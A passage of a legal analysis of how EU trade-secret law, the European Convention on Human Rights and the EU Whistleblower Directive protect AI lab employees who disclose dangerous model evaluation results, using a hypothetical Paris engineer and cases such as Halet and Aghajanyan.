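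The typical case in the study was also very different from a dispute over AI safety. Former employees made up 38% of defendants, but the information at issue was more often commercial than technical, with customer lists and marketing data among the most common subjects. One of the 18 cases that EUIPO summarises in detail, a Luxembourg criminal judgment of March 2017, does concern freedom of information. It arose from the LuxLeaks affair, in which employees of an accounting firm gave a journalist documents about companies' tax arrangements. The court ruled before the deadline for implementing the directive and relied on the European Convention.

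Courts found an infringement in only 27% of the proceedings in which they decided the issue. The most common defence was that the information was already generally known, followed by the claim that the company had not taken reasonable steps to protect it. In Poland, defendants raised the second defence 11 times and won every time.

A whistleblower should therefore challenge the existence of the trade secret before turning to Article 5. The Paris engineer's contract may even help, because it forbids disclosing any internal information. In 2020 a labour court in Düsseldorf refused to protect an employer's document partly because only a very general confidentiality clause covered it. EUIPO found more broadly that companies need to identify what their confidentiality agreements protect. An AI lab that restricts access to its evaluation results would still be in a stronger position than the employer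 in Düsseldorf.

The Court of Justice has not filled the gap. The main trade-secret cases that Dubey discusses concern public procurement, credit scoring and access to documents held by the EU's medicines agency. The Commission was due to evaluate the directive by 9 June 2026, but it does not appear to have published its evaluation by early December. Until it does, EUIPO's figures are the best available evidence of how courts use the law, although they predate the AI Act.

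### Interim orders

A lab that learns of a planned disclosure will probably ask for an interim injunction, a temporary ban on using or disclosing the secret until the trial. The lab must first satisfy the court "with a sufficient degree of certainty" that a trade secret exists, that it belongs to the lab and that an unlawful disclosure has happened or is imminent. The court must then consider whether an order would be proportionate, taking into account the value of the secret, the engineer's conduct, the public interest and fundamental rights. The engineer should raise Article 5 at this stage, because the lab has no right to an order if the disclosure falls under one of its exceptions.

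The engineer may have only days to collect evidence of misconduct, while the lab only needs to produce a contract and a confidential file. A judge who is unsure may prefer to keep the information secret for now, because a mistaken publication cannot be undone. But delay can also do irreversible harm if the information concerns a danger to the public. The engineer's best response may be to propose a narrower order, such as one that forbids publication but allows a report to a regulator.

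*Trade Secrets Litigation Trends* (Borghi, Khan and Ivanov, 2024) describes a June 2023 case in which a Barcelona appeal court refused an injunction because the company had not proved that it had a trade secret. The court added that an employee's confidentiality agreement does not make everything the employee learns a protected secret.

An order to secure evidence is easier to get. In a dispute between two Italian machinery companies, a Milan judge let the claimant inspect the defendant's products and documents before the defendant had been heard, but refused an immediate ban on using the alleged secrets. The judge considered inspection much less harmful to a business than a ban. That reasoning applies better to competitors than to whistleblowers, because inspecting the engineer's laptop could reveal which journalist they had contacted and which colleagues had helped them.

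The engineer can have an interim injunction lifted if the lab does not start a full lawsuit within the period set by the judge or, if the judge sets none, within 20 working days or 31 calendar days, whichever is longer. The court can require the lab to deposit money in case the injunction proves unjustified, and can order it to compensate the engineer if there was no unlawful disclosure. EUIPO found no case in which a court had required such a deposit or later revoked an interim measure, but its information on interim measures was incomplete.

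### Trial and damages

At trial, the court can close hearings and restrict access to documents that contain the alleged secret. The engineer and their lawyer must be able to see the evidence, but they may not disclose secrets they learn from the proceedings, such as those in test records, even if those records help the engineer win.

If the lab wins, the court can order the engineer to stop disclosing the secret and to destroy or return the files, and it can impose repeated fines if the engineer disobeys. In deciding what to order, the court must again consider proportionality, including the public interest. An injunction is of little use once the information is public, so a lab that sues after publication will mainly want damages.

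EUIPO could identify the damages awarded in 60 cases, and they ranged from €1,000 to almost €7.9 million. The median was about €33,000, but a few very large awards raised the average to about €411,000. Courts usually based damages on economic loss, although a court in Cyprus awarded three months of the defendant's salary. A lab could claim far more than the median if a rival used the leaked information. If the lab's loss came only from customers learning that the model was dangerous, the engineer should argue that the misconduct caused the loss and the disclosure only revealed the misconduct.

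The directive's optional limit on the damages employees owe covers only unintentional disclosures, but some national employment laws go further. In France, an employee generally owes the employer damages only for *faute lourde*, a fault committed with intent to harm the employer. The Paris engineer disclosed the score deliberately, but that does not prove intent to harm the lab. This rule could therefore protect the engineer from damages even if no Article 5 exception applied, although it would not prevent an injunction or a dismissal.

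### Abusive lawsuits

A lab may sue mainly to frighten the engineer and anyone else thinking of speaking up. Under Article 7 of the Trade Secrets Directive, if a claim is manifestly unfounded and was brought in bad faith, a court can penalise the company or order it to pay the defendant damages. French law allows a civil fine of up to 20% of the damages claimed, or up to €60,000 if the company claimed none.

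These penalties are rare. EUIPO counted 36 counterclaims for bad faith, of which five succeeded, three in France and two in Italy. They are also of limited use to whistleblowers, because a lab usually has at least an arguable claim against an engineer who disclosed a confidential score, even if Article 5 later defeats it.

Directive (EU) 2024/1069 targets strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs), which are meant to silence people on matters of public interest. Member states had until 7 May 2026 to implement it. The directive lets courts dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early, and the claimant must show that the claim is good enough to continue. In abusive cases, the court can also require a deposit for the defendant's costs, make the claimant pay those costs and impose penalties. The directive covers statements on public health and safety and actions that directly support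 such statements, so it should apply to an engineer who gives a journalist information about a dangerous model.

Early dismissal has the same weakness as Article 7, because a claim based on a real confidentiality agreement will rarely be manifestly unfounded. The rules on costs and penalties are more promising, since a claim can be abusive even if part of it has merit. A demand for €50 million from an engineer who showed one test score to a reporter would be good evidence of abuse.

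The directive applies only to civil cases with a cross-border element. A suit by an American parent company against the Paris engineer would qualify. If the French subsidiary sued in Paris, it would probably argue that the dispute was purely French, and the engineer would reply that the lab had trained the model in California and sold it across Europe.

A lab could instead sue in the United States. If the American case is abusive, the 2024 directive lets an engineer who lives in the EU claim compensation from the lab in their home courts. Courts in the EU must also refuse to enforce an American judgment against the engineer if they consider the lawsuit abusive or manifestly unfounded under their own law.

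## How the European Court of Human Rights weighs a disclosure

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions on free expression that are "necessary in a democratic society". Protecting the rights of others and preventing the disclosure of confidential information are both permitted reasons, and both will usually favour an AI lab. If the Paris engineer relies on free expression, the judge therefore has to decide whether the dismissal, fine or injunction is proportionate.

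The Strasbourg court weighs a whistleblower's disclosure using the six criteria from *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). It revised them in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), its leading judgment on leaks from a private company.

### How Article 10 reaches a private company

The Convention binds only states, but it requires them to protect free expression as well as refrain from restricting it. This duty extends to relations between private employers and their staff, so France would be responsible if its courts upheld the engineer's dismissal without properly considering Article 10.

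In *Aghajanyan v. Armenia* (2024), a 90% privately owned chemical factory had dismissed a researcher for what he told a journalist. Because the Armenian state had not dismissed him, the Strasbourg court examined how the Armenian courts had handled his claim against the factory. They had upheld the dismissal without weighing his freedom of expression, and the Strasbourg court ruled against Armenia. In a note on the case, *European Court of Human Rights*, Voorhoof (2024) places it in a line of judgments on relations between private parties that goes back to a Spanish case of 2000.

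A state is more directly responsible when its courts impose the penalty. Fines, damages awards and injunctions are all acts of the state, even if a company asked for them. In *Hrachya Harutyunyan v. Armenia* (2024), a man had written privately to a former colleague's superiors, alleging that the colleague was corrupt. The colleague won so much in defamation damages that the man lost his flat and car. The Strasbourg court found a violation, partly because the Armenian courts had not explained why the colleague's reputation outweighed the general interest.

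The engineer would have to raise Article 10 in the French courts first, and then apply to the Strasbourg court within four months of the final French decision. The Strasbourg court does not retry the case. It needs strong reasons to disagree with national judges who have applied its criteria carefully, but it can find a violation because the national judges ignored those criteria.

A win in Strasbourg may come too late to help much. The Armenian researcher lost his job in May 2010 and won his case in October 2024. The court awarded him €4,500 for non-financial harm and €1,600 for costs, but rejected his claim for almost €16,000 in lost salary. Iacob Guja, the Moldovan press officer after whom the criteria are named, received €10,000 and his costs. His employer later dismissed him again, and in 2018 the court found a second violation. Article 10 is therefore most useful to an employee whose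 national court applies it properly from the start.

### The same standard in EU law

The EU is not a party to the Convention, but Article 52(3) of its Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the Strasbourg criteria a minimum standard in EU law. EU law can protect free expression more strongly.

The Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law. A French judge who hears a trade-secret claim is implementing EU law, because the French rules come from the Trade Secrets Directive. The judge can ask the EU's Court of Justice how the Charter affects the directive's exception for free expression. Recital 33 of the Whistleblower Directive also refers to the Strasbourg criteria when it explains why the directive protects public disclosures.

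A dismissal unconnected with EU law falls outside the Charter. The engineer would then rely on the Convention, which French courts apply directly.

### The six criteria

*Halet* lists the criteria, which here take the form of questions:

- **Channel:** could the employee have dealt with the problem effectively in a more discreet way?
- **Authenticity:** is the information genuine, and did the employee check it as far as possible?
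- **Good faith:** did the employee act for the public, or for money or out of resentment?
- **Public interest:** how much does the information matter to the public?
- **Detriment:** what harm does the disclosure do?
- **Severity of the sanction:** how heavy is the penalty, and will it deter other people from speaking?

The criteria have no fixed order or ranking. The court looks at each of them and then decides on all of them together.

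The European Court of Human Rights' criteria for protecting whistleblowers apply to people who owe a duty of confidentiality and have learned something through their work that few others know. A contractor can qualify as well as an employee, because the actual working relationship matters more than its legal form. *Article 10 Whistle-blowing*, an overview of the case law by the court's registry, contrasts these people with a Hungarian actor who told journalists the terms of his contract despite a confidentiality clause. He was not exposing wrongdoing, nor was he one of only a few people who knew the facts, and in 2024 the court upheld his fine. An AI evaluation result should count as known to few people even if several hundred staff can open the file, since nobody outside the lab can.

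A person who does not count as a whistleblower can still win under the general rules on free expression. *Dismissal of bank employee for email criticising company shortcomings* (2024), a press release from the court, reports that a Turkish employee won this way after being dismissed for criticising an executive's management methods in an email to the human resources department.

### When an employee can go outside the company

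In *Guja*, the court held that an employee should normally go first to a superior or another competent authority, and to the public only as a last resort. Guja had gone straight to a newspaper. One of the letters he leaked came from the deputy speaker of parliament, who urged the prosecutor general to intervene personally in the case of four police officers under investigation for ill-treating detainees. The court accepted that Guja could go to the press because Moldova had no procedure for employees to report irregularities, and because the prosecutor general had known about the letter for about six months and seemed to have given in to the pressure.

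In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), the court applied the criteria to an ordinary employment contract. Brigitte Heinisch, a geriatric nurse in Berlin, and her colleagues had repeatedly complained to management about understaffing, and an inspection had found serious shortcomings in care. She filed a criminal complaint against her employer, which dismissed her without notice. The court found a violation. It accepted that internal complaints had not worked, and it counted in her favour that she had not immediately turned to the media. The state of Berlin owned most of the company, although the judgment is often treated as a private-sector case.

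An employee who skips internal channels takes a risk, even when reporting to a public authority. In *Bathellier v. France* (2010), an employee of an energy company had written to the prefect, the central government's local representative, about the condition of the electricity network. The employee knew of internal channels and had no convincing reason for not using them. The court rejected the employee's complaint to it without a full examination.

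The court has since become more flexible. In *Halet*, it accepted that an employee may go directly outside the organisation if the internal channel is unreliable or ineffective, if the employee is likely to face retaliation, or if the problem concerns the employer's core business. It also stressed that the right channel depends on the circumstances. An AI engineer who wants to go straight to a regulator is still safer under the Whistleblower Directive, which does not require an internal report first.

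### Mistakes and motives

An employee who discloses information that turns out to be wrong can still be protected, but only if they checked it carefully. The court applied this duty strictly in *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021). A hospital doctor suspected from electronic patient files that a colleague had carried out active euthanasia, and filed a criminal complaint. The patients' paper files would have shown that the suspicion was unfounded. The court did not doubt that the doctor believed the accusation, and it recognised a considerable public interest in it, but it found no violation because the doctor had not checked the facts as far as the circumstances allowed.

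The Paris engineer is in a similar position if the lab added a filter shortly before the release. The engineer would probably keep Article 10 protection if they asked the deployment team and got a false or evasive answer, but might lose it if they never asked, unless asking would have exposed them to retaliation. The seriousness of the accusation was a reason to be more careful in *Gawlik*, and seriousness does not excuse a failure to check.

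The court also considers whether the employee acted out of a grudge or for personal advantage. It infers motive from the content of the disclosure and the choice of recipient. In *Norman v. the United Kingdom* (2021), it did not regard a prison officer who had sold information to a journalist as a whistleblower. An AI researcher who gives test results to a biosecurity agency without payment has a much better case than one who offers them to a competitor in a job interview.

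### The LuxLeaks judgment

Raphaël Halet worked in Luxembourg for the accounting firm PwC, which helped multinational companies obtain favourable tax rulings from the authorities. In 2010 a departing auditor copied 45,000 pages of PwC's documents, which he later gave to a journalist. Halet contacted the journalist after a television programme about the documents in May 2012, and over the following months he supplied 16 more (14 client tax returns and two covering letters). The journalist used some of these in a second programme, and all 16 appeared online in 2014 as part of the LuxLeaks publications.

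PwC dismissed Halet with notice. Under a settlement, PwC limited its compensation claim to a symbolic €1 but could register a €10 million mortgage over his property. After PwC filed a complaint, an investigating judge charged him with several crimes, including theft from his employer and breach of professional secrecy. The trial court gave him a nine-month suspended prison sentence and a €1,000 fine.

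The appeal court removed the prison sentence in March 2017 but kept the fine. It cleared Halet of breaching commercial secrecy, because clients' tax returns were not PwC's own commercial secrets. It then applied the Guja criteria and found that he met all of them except detriment. In its view, the tax returns contained no "essential, new and previously unknown" information, so the harm to PwC outweighed their value to the public. Luxembourg's highest court upheld the judgment in 2018, and a seven-judge chamber in Strasbourg agreed by five votes to two in 2021.

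The Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges that hears the most important cases, reversed that decision in February 2023 by 12 votes to 5. The court's reasoning on each criterion matters for later cases.

The court accepted that Halet could go directly to the media. PwC's tax work was lawful and was its normal business, so a complaint to a manager would have achieved nothing. Nobody disputed that the documents were genuine or that he had acted in good faith.

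The court disagreed with the Luxembourg judges about the public interest in the disclosure. It reasoned that a public debate can continue for years, and that people may have to raise an alarm several times before anyone acts. It also found that ordinary taxpayers could understand a tax return more easily than a complicated tax ruling. This reasoning would help an AI employee who supplies documents to confirm a danger that newspapers have already reported.

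Halet asked the court to drop the detriment criterion, under which it considered harm to the employer, partly because the Whistleblower Directive has no such criterion. The court refused and instead widened it to cover all the harm a disclosure does to the employer, third parties and the public. The Luxembourg judges had considered only PwC's losses and had not assessed how large they were. PwC had a difficult year but then grew. The court also considered the harm to the clients' reputations and the public interest in preventing theft and preserving professional secrecy, but still decided that the value of the disclosure outweighed the harm.

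The fine was small, but the court objected to the conviction itself, which came on top of the dismissal and could frighten other whistleblowers. It awarded Halet €15,000 in damages and €40,000 for costs.

An AI engineer normally has only a contractual duty of confidentiality, whereas Halet also broke a duty of professional secrecy that the criminal law enforces. In this respect the engineer has the stronger case. But a leaked safety document, unlike a tax return, could help someone hurt people. If it explained how to get dangerous instructions from a model, the harm to the public would count against the engineer even if the lab lost no money.

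How much an employee copies also matters. Luxembourg's highest court held that the auditor's defence had to cover both taking the tax documents and handing them over, since it would otherwise be worthless. He was then acquitted over the tax documents, but not over the internal training material he had taken at the same time.

### Three grades of public interest

In *Halet*, the court distinguishes three kinds of information that can justify a breach of confidence. The public interest is normally strongest for the first kind and weakest for the last.

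| What the information concerns | Example from the case law | Possible example at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful acts or practices | Suspected euthanasia in a hospital (*Gawlik*) | The lab hides an incident that it must report by law |
| Lawful but reprehensible conduct | Staff shortages in a nursing home (*Heinisch*) | The lab releases a model in breach of its own safety policy |
| A matter of public debate about possible harm to the public interest | None before *Halet* | The lab lawfully develops a model with a disputed but dangerous capability |

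The second category in *Halet*, conduct that is reprehensible but not illegal, supports the broad reading of "misconduct" and "wrongdoing" in the Trade Secrets Directive. The directive's French version also uses the word *répréhensible*, so a French judge would have good reason to interpret the two texts consistently.

The court did not say which category Halet's own disclosure belonged to. Four of the dissenting judges put it in the second and therefore thought the majority had no need to create the third.

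### A dangerous capability that breaks no rule

An engineer who reveals a dangerous capability should first check whether the lab's conduct is open to criticism. In the Paris example, the lab's breach of its own policy and its incomplete public summary could well be reprehensible, which would put the disclosure in the second category.

If the lab has behaved responsibly, only the third category is left, and it is uncertain whether that covers private companies. The court introduces the category by referring to information about how public authorities function. Two paragraphs later, it speaks more generally of "a matter that sparks a debate" and adds that information about companies can also be of public interest, because they knowingly expose their conduct to scrutiny. The four dissenters took this to mean that the new category could include private parties, which is probably the better reading.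 The engineer would have a stronger case if the disclosure also concerned the authorities, for example by showing that a regulator had known about the capability and done nothing.

A disclosure in the lowest category can still be of real public interest. In its general case law on free expression, the court asks whether a matter affects people's well-being or the life of the community, and a model that could help someone start an epidemic clearly does. The Council of Europe's 2014 recommendation on whistleblowers, which the court often cites, also covers reports of a "threat" to the public interest, even without misconduct.

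The stronger objection is that the disclosure may achieve little. The court says whistleblowing is meant to bring about change as well as inform people. If the lab has already restricted access to the model and started work on safeguards, publication may only tell malicious people what the model can do. The employee would then find it hard to justify going to a newspaper, but much easier to defend a confidential warning to a public health agency that could prepare for the danger.

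The engineer also cannot assume that they would be free to go directly to the media, as Halet was. PwC's managers would not have ended the firm's tax business, but many AI labs have safety teams whose job is to respond to dangerous test results. A court would normally expect the engineer to report to the safety team first. That expectation would be weaker if senior managers had seen the score and decided to release the model anyway.

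### When the employer calls a danger a commercial secret

*Aghajanyan* is in some ways closer to an AI case than *Halet*, because Halet had not disclosed his employer's commercial secrets. Ishkhan Aghajanyan was a senior researcher at the Nairit chemical factory in Yerevan. The factory's rules defined a commercial secret much as the Trade Secrets Directive does, and listed production capacity, current experiments and the storage of raw materials as examples.

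Between 2006 and 2010 Aghajanyan repeatedly warned his managers about a flammable by-product stored at the factory, and proposed turning it into protective paint. In April 2010 a newspaper published an interview in which he warned that 1,000 tons of the by-product could catch fire at any moment. He also complained about salaries and called the factory a zoo. The factory dismissed him without notice the following month. In August 2017, according to press reports, there was an explosion and fire in the part of the factory where the by-product was stored.

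The Armenian courts had only compared the interview with the factory's list of commercial secrets and found a match. The Strasbourg court held unanimously that this was not enough. Before upholding such a severe penalty, the Armenian courts should have examined what he said and whether it was true, why he said it, whether he could have raised the matter effectively with his superiors, and what damage the factory had suffered. They should also have considered a milder penalty. The Strasbourg court also noted a contradiction in the case, since the factory had dismissed him for spreading false information, yet the Armenian courts treated the same statements as secrets.

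A lab therefore cannot win an Article 10 case just by showing that a test result is on its list of confidential information. *Towards a More Conventional Approach* (Murray, 2025) concludes that *Aghajanyan* reinforces strong protection for certain kinds of speech, even if the employee has contractual duties to the employer. The judgment also suggests that a danger can be important enough to discuss publicly without proof that anyone broke the law. The court called the matter very sensitive and important, and did not ask whether the factory was storing the substance illegally.

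*Aghajanyan* has limits as a precedent, however. The court criticised the Armenian judges' reasoning but did not decide that every statement in the interview deserved protection. A national court that considered all the relevant factors could still rule for the employer. The court also did not formally treat Aghajanyan as a whistleblower, and the registry's overview lists the judgment only as a related case.

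*Hrachya Harutyunyan*, decided six weeks earlier, does count as a whistleblowing case. It extends the criteria to information obtained after leaving the job, which could help former lab employees who still get information from old colleagues. The overview, which the registry last updated in February 2026, gives no example from 2025 or 2026 and still lists *Guja* and *Halet* as the leading cases.

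### Can an employee predict the outcome?

In the main dissent in *Halet*, four judges argued that the judgment left whistleblowers and prosecutors without usable guidance. They said that unlawful conduct is fairly easy to identify, but that reprehensible conduct is harder to identify and almost anything can spark a public debate. Their examples were a political leader's health and a politician's bank balance, which doctors and banks have good reason to keep secret. The fifth dissenter, Judge Kjølbro, also rejected the third category, information that sparks public debate.

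The majority's partial answer was that a judge must always consider the interest that a duty of secrecy protects. That interest would therefore weigh much more heavily against a doctor who reveals a patient's illness than against an engineer who reveals a company's test score. But the engineer still has to guess the result, because this requirement specifies only what the judge must weigh.

The history of the case supports the dissenters. The Luxembourg appeal court had considered each of the criteria, and the Grand Chamber praised its diligence before overruling it. Across the two Strasbourg judgments, judges cast 14 votes for Halet and ten against him. If experienced judges with all the evidence disagreed this much, an employee could hardly have known before sending the documents whether the disclosure would be protected.

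Commentators have also questioned whether a general right to free expression is the right tool. The full title of Miñarro Yanini (2025), *Protection of employees reporting on environmental risks arising from industrial activities*, a commentary on *Aghajanyan*, calls it "a solution, but not the appropriate one". The German organisation Whistleblower-Netzwerk, however, told the Grand Chamber that the Guja criteria had provided legal certainty for years. It was more worried about the Luxembourg court's new test, which would require a whistleblower to know in advance whether information would count as "essential" and "new".

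The best argument for deciding case by case is that a fixed definition of "whistleblower" would exclude people who deserve protection. A rule limited to illegal conduct would have excluded Halet. The definition he proposed to the court, a person who reveals "moral or criminal wrongdoing", would exclude an engineer who reveals a dangerous capability in a lab that has done nothing wrong. The court declined to define the term. Flexibility is particularly valuable for AI because nobody can list in advance every danger a new model might create.

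This argument justifies keeping an open test for unusual cases, but not making every whistleblower depend on one. A legislature can promise protection to anyone who meets fixed conditions and leave courts to decide other cases under Article 10. The EU has done this in the Whistleblower Directive for people who report breaches of certain laws.

An engineer whose concern falls outside that directive can control some of what a judge will examine by checking the test result, raising the concern internally if that is safe, asking for no money and disclosing no more than necessary. But the judge will also compare the danger to the public with the harm from the disclosure. The engineer cannot control how the judge makes that comparison, which decided the case in *Halet*.

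## Protection under the EU Whistleblower Directive

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects an engineer who meets its conditions on what they reasonably believed, what they disclosed and whom they told. A judge does not also have to find that the disclosure did more good than harm. However, the directive covers fewer subjects than Article 10, because the information must concern a breach of an EU law it lists.

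### Who the directive covers

Article 4 protects people who learn of a breach through their work, paid or unpaid. At an AI lab this includes employees, freelancers, trainees, shareholders and board members, as well as the staff of contractors and suppliers. Former employees can report what they learned in the job, and applicants can report what they learned while applying, such as a researcher who hears in an interview that the lab has stopped testing for biological risks. Nationality is irrelevant, so an American engineer in the Paris office has the same protection as a French one.

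The directive also protects some people who report nothing themselves. A colleague who confidentially helps the engineer write the report is a "facilitator", and the lab may not punish them for it. Nor may it retaliate against the engineer's partner if the partner works there too, or cancel a contract with a consultancy because one of the consultancy's staff made a report. Koivula and Koch point out in their guide that only individuals can be facilitators, so they do not count support organisations as covered.

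The directive does not protect a flatmate who sees the test score on the engineer's laptop. According to Recital 36, the protection exists because people depend economically on those they work for, and the flatmate does not depend on the lab.

### What the engineer has to believe

Under Article 6(1), the engineer needs reasonable grounds to believe, at the time of reporting, that the information is true and falls within the directive's scope. If the lab had added a filter before the release and told only the deployment team, the engineer was mistaken but can still be protected.

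Recital 32 refers to the information available to the person at the time, so the test is probably easier to meet than the duty to verify on which the hospital doctor lost in *Gawlik*. But an engineer who could safely have asked the deployment team still takes a risk by not asking.

The Directive covers reasonable suspicions, including suspicions that a breach is very likely to happen or that someone has tried to conceal one. Recital 43 excludes unsubstantiated rumours and information that is already fully public. An employee who has only heard a rumour that a biological test went badly would need stronger evidence.

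The belief about scope could be harder to establish at an AI lab, because the AI Act is new and few engineers have read it. The Paris engineer knows the lab broke its own policy, but also needs some reason to think it broke a law on the directive's list or defeated that law's purpose. A note of which article seemed relevant, or advice from a lawyer, would help show later that the belief was reasonable. Anyone who knowingly reports false information gets no protection, and member states must provide penalties for it.

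### How a report becomes a lawful disclosure

Suppose the engineer sends the score and the lab's written threshold to a competent authority, and the lab sues for disclosure of a trade secret. The defence works like this:

1. The engineer meets the conditions of Article 6(1), which include using one of the directive's three routes: an internal report, an external report or, in limited circumstances, a public disclosure.
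2. The engineer also had reasonable grounds to believe that disclosing the score and the threshold was necessary to reveal the breach. Under Article 21(2), the engineer has then broken no restriction on disclosure and incurs no liability "of any kind" for the report.
3. Article 21(7) classifies the disclosure as lawful under Article 3(2) of the Trade Secrets Directive.
4. Article 3(2) makes the acquisition, use or disclosure of a trade secret lawful to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it. The lab's claim fails because there was no unlawful disclosure, and the court does not have to consider the exceptions in Article 5.

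The directive's definition of "information on breaches" includes reasonable suspicions, so the engineer does not lose immunity because of an honest mistake about whether a breach took place. The immunity also extends beyond trade-secret claims. Recital 91 mentions civil, criminal, administrative and employment-related liability, and Article 21(7) lists lawsuits for defamation, copyright infringement and breach of data protection rules.

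The necessity test applies to each piece of information, and Recital 91 denies protection for "superfluous" material that the person had no good reason to include. As under Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, the score and the threshold are easier to justify than the lab's full set of test questions. If the engineer sends too much, ordinary law governs the excess, though Article 5 may still help. The Whistleblower Directive's immunity for obtaining information does not cover acquiring files through a separate crime such as hacking.

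Lawyer-client communications and classified information need special care at an AI lab because the directive does not affect the rules that protect their confidentiality. A memo in which the lab's lawyers discuss whether a release is legal may be the most incriminating document an employee has and also the least safe to send. The rules on classified information could matter if a government has classified the results of a test it ran with the lab.

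### Comparison with the Article 5 defence

An employee who reports wrongdoing can rely on the Whistleblower Directive, the wrongdoing exception in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, or both.

| | Whistleblower Directive | Article 5, wrongdoing exception |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Breach of a listed EU law | Misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity |
| Timing | Past, present or very likely | Apparently only past or present |
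| Motive | Irrelevant | Must have acted to protect the general public interest |
| Honest mistake | Protected if the belief was reasonable | Court may excuse it, but need not |
| Burden of proof | Company should prove that the conditions are not met (Recital 97) | In practice on the employee |
| Recipient | Must follow one of the three routes | No fixed rule |
| Dismissal | Prohibited | No rule |

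The directives' different treatment of motive could decide a case. A researcher who has joined a rival lab and reports a former employer's illegal release might fail the purpose test in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, but Recital 32 of the Whistleblower Directive makes motives irrelevant. Koivula and Koch advise that disclosing a trade secret must also serve the public interest, but Article 21 of the Whistleblower Directive contains no such condition.

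The advantage on the burden of proof is less secure. Recital 97 puts the burden on the company that sues, but Article 21(7) only gives whistleblowers the right to "rely on" their report to have the case dismissed. A national court could read those words as an ordinary defence, which the defendant has to prove. The engineer should therefore keep a copy of the report, the authority's acknowledgement and a note of why each attachment was necessary.

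An employee who suspects a breach of the AI Act is much safer reporting it under the Whistleblower Directive than relying on the exceptions in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive. Article 5 is still worth pleading as a fallback in case the court decides that the concern fell outside the Whistleblower Directive's scope or that the employee used the wrong channel. Recital 98 of the Whistleblower Directive confirms that the Trade Secrets Directive's exceptions remain available for disclosures that the Whistleblower Directive does not cover.

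### A dismissal two weeks after a report

Article 19 prohibits retaliation, including threats and attempts. Recital 87 extends this to acts by managers and colleagues that the employer encourages or tolerates. An employer can still dismiss someone for reasons unrelated to the report, and most disputes will be about whether the reasons were in fact unrelated.

Suppose the Paris engineer reports the score to an authority on 1 October, and the lab dismisses them on 15 October for mishandling sensitive information. OpenAI gave a similar reason for dismissing three employees in autumn 2026. Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the three say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety.

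Under Article 21(5), the engineer has to prove only the report and the dismissal, for which the authority's acknowledgement and the dismissal letter would normally be enough. The court then presumes that the lab dismissed the engineer because of the report, and the lab has to prove otherwise. The two-week gap is useful evidence, but the presumption does not depend on it.

The outcome depends on the lab's explanation for the dismissal. If the "mishandling" was the report itself, the lab loses, because under Article 21(2) a protected report breaches no duty of secrecy. If the engineer had also sent unrelated source code to a friend at another lab, the dismissal might be justified. The lab could also show, preferably with documents from August, that it had chosen the engineer for redundancy that month. Or it could try to prove that nobody who took the decision knew about the report. This is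 plausible after an external report, since the authority must keep the engineer's identity confidential.

Cases in which the employer had mixed reasons are more difficult. Article 21(5) requires the employer to prove "duly justified grounds", whereas Recital 93 requires it to prove that its action was "not linked in any way" to the report. Suppose the engineer did break a minor security rule, but the lab usually gives only a warning for this. The lab could say that the breach was a justified ground. The engineer could reply that the lab would not have dismissed anyone else for it, so the report must have played some part. The recital's wording fits the purpose of Article 21(5) better, because a large employer can find a minor infraction in almost anyone's record.

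### Remedies

Article 21(8) entitles a whistleblower who wins to full compensation "in accordance with national law". Recital 94 mentions reinstatement, lost wages, future loss of income, legal costs, medical costs, and pain and suffering. At an AI lab, the largest loss may be unvested shares, which a court would have to include for compensation to be full.

Recital 95 warns that larger organisations might systematically pay compensation instead of reinstating whistleblowers. This concern is relevant to AI labs, because a company that can afford to compensate every whistleblower can still dismiss them, which may deter other staff from reporting.

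Article 21(6) also requires access to interim relief, which could include an order suspending the dismissal until the trial. Without such an order, the engineer may go years without a salary and, if reinstated, will return to a lab whose models have changed substantially. Member states must also provide free advice and, in some proceedings, legal aid, but financial support is optional. Article 23 requires them to punish retaliation, attempts to hinder reports and vexatious lawsuits against whistleblowers.

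### Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements

Under Article 24, no agreement, policy or condition of employment can waive or limit the rights in the directive. Recital 91 applies this to loyalty clauses and non-disclosure agreements. The Paris engineer's contract forbids disclosing any internal information, but the lab cannot use that clause to block or punish a protected report. Article 24 also covers an arbitration clause signed before any dispute, so the lab cannot use one to take away the engineer's rights and remedies.

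The agreement remains valid for everything else, so the confidentiality clause still applies if the engineer describes the lab's training methods at a conference. A promise not to criticise the company likewise cannot prevent a report about a breach, but it may still prevent a former employee from saying on a podcast that the lab's managers are reckless. The employee would then have to rely on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights or national contract law.

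Article 24's effect on settlements is less clear. A dismissed engineer may want to give up a retaliation claim in return for money. Read literally, the article forbids this, but its reference to "pre-dispute" arbitration suggests that people may have more freedom once a dispute exists. A settlement should not be able to stop the engineer from reporting again.

The directive's definition of retaliation covers only acts prompted by a report. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo stood to lose his vested equity in OpenAI for refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement when he left. If he had worked under the law of an EU country, the agreement could not have stopped him from reporting a breach. Cancelling his equity because of such a report would have been retaliation, since the directive protects former employees and covers financial loss. But OpenAI threatened the equity because he would not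 sign, before any report, so the threat falls outside the definition. It might still count as an attempt to hinder reporting if the agreement was broad enough to cover reports to authorities.

The June 2024 "Right to Warn" letter asked AI companies not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to create an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other processes fail. It accepted that employees who raise concerns should protect trade secrets appropriately. The Whistleblower Directive goes further for breaches, because it makes disclosing a trade secret lawful when this is necessary to reveal the breach. But it offers less than the letter requested for dangers that involve no breach, which were the letter's main concern.

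After the exit agreements came to light in May 2024, OpenAI told former employees in a memo later that month that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from non-disparagement terms unless those terms were mutual. The AI Act joined the directive's list in August 2026, so a lab employee in the EU no longer has to frame an AI safety concern as, for example, a product safety or data protection issue. Confidentiality agreements remain common, however. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind staff in London were objecting in November 2026 to legally binding limits on what they could say about AI. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* identifies non-disclosure agreements as the obstacle. Britain has left the EU, so Article 24 does not bind its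 courts.

### How well member states have carried out the directive

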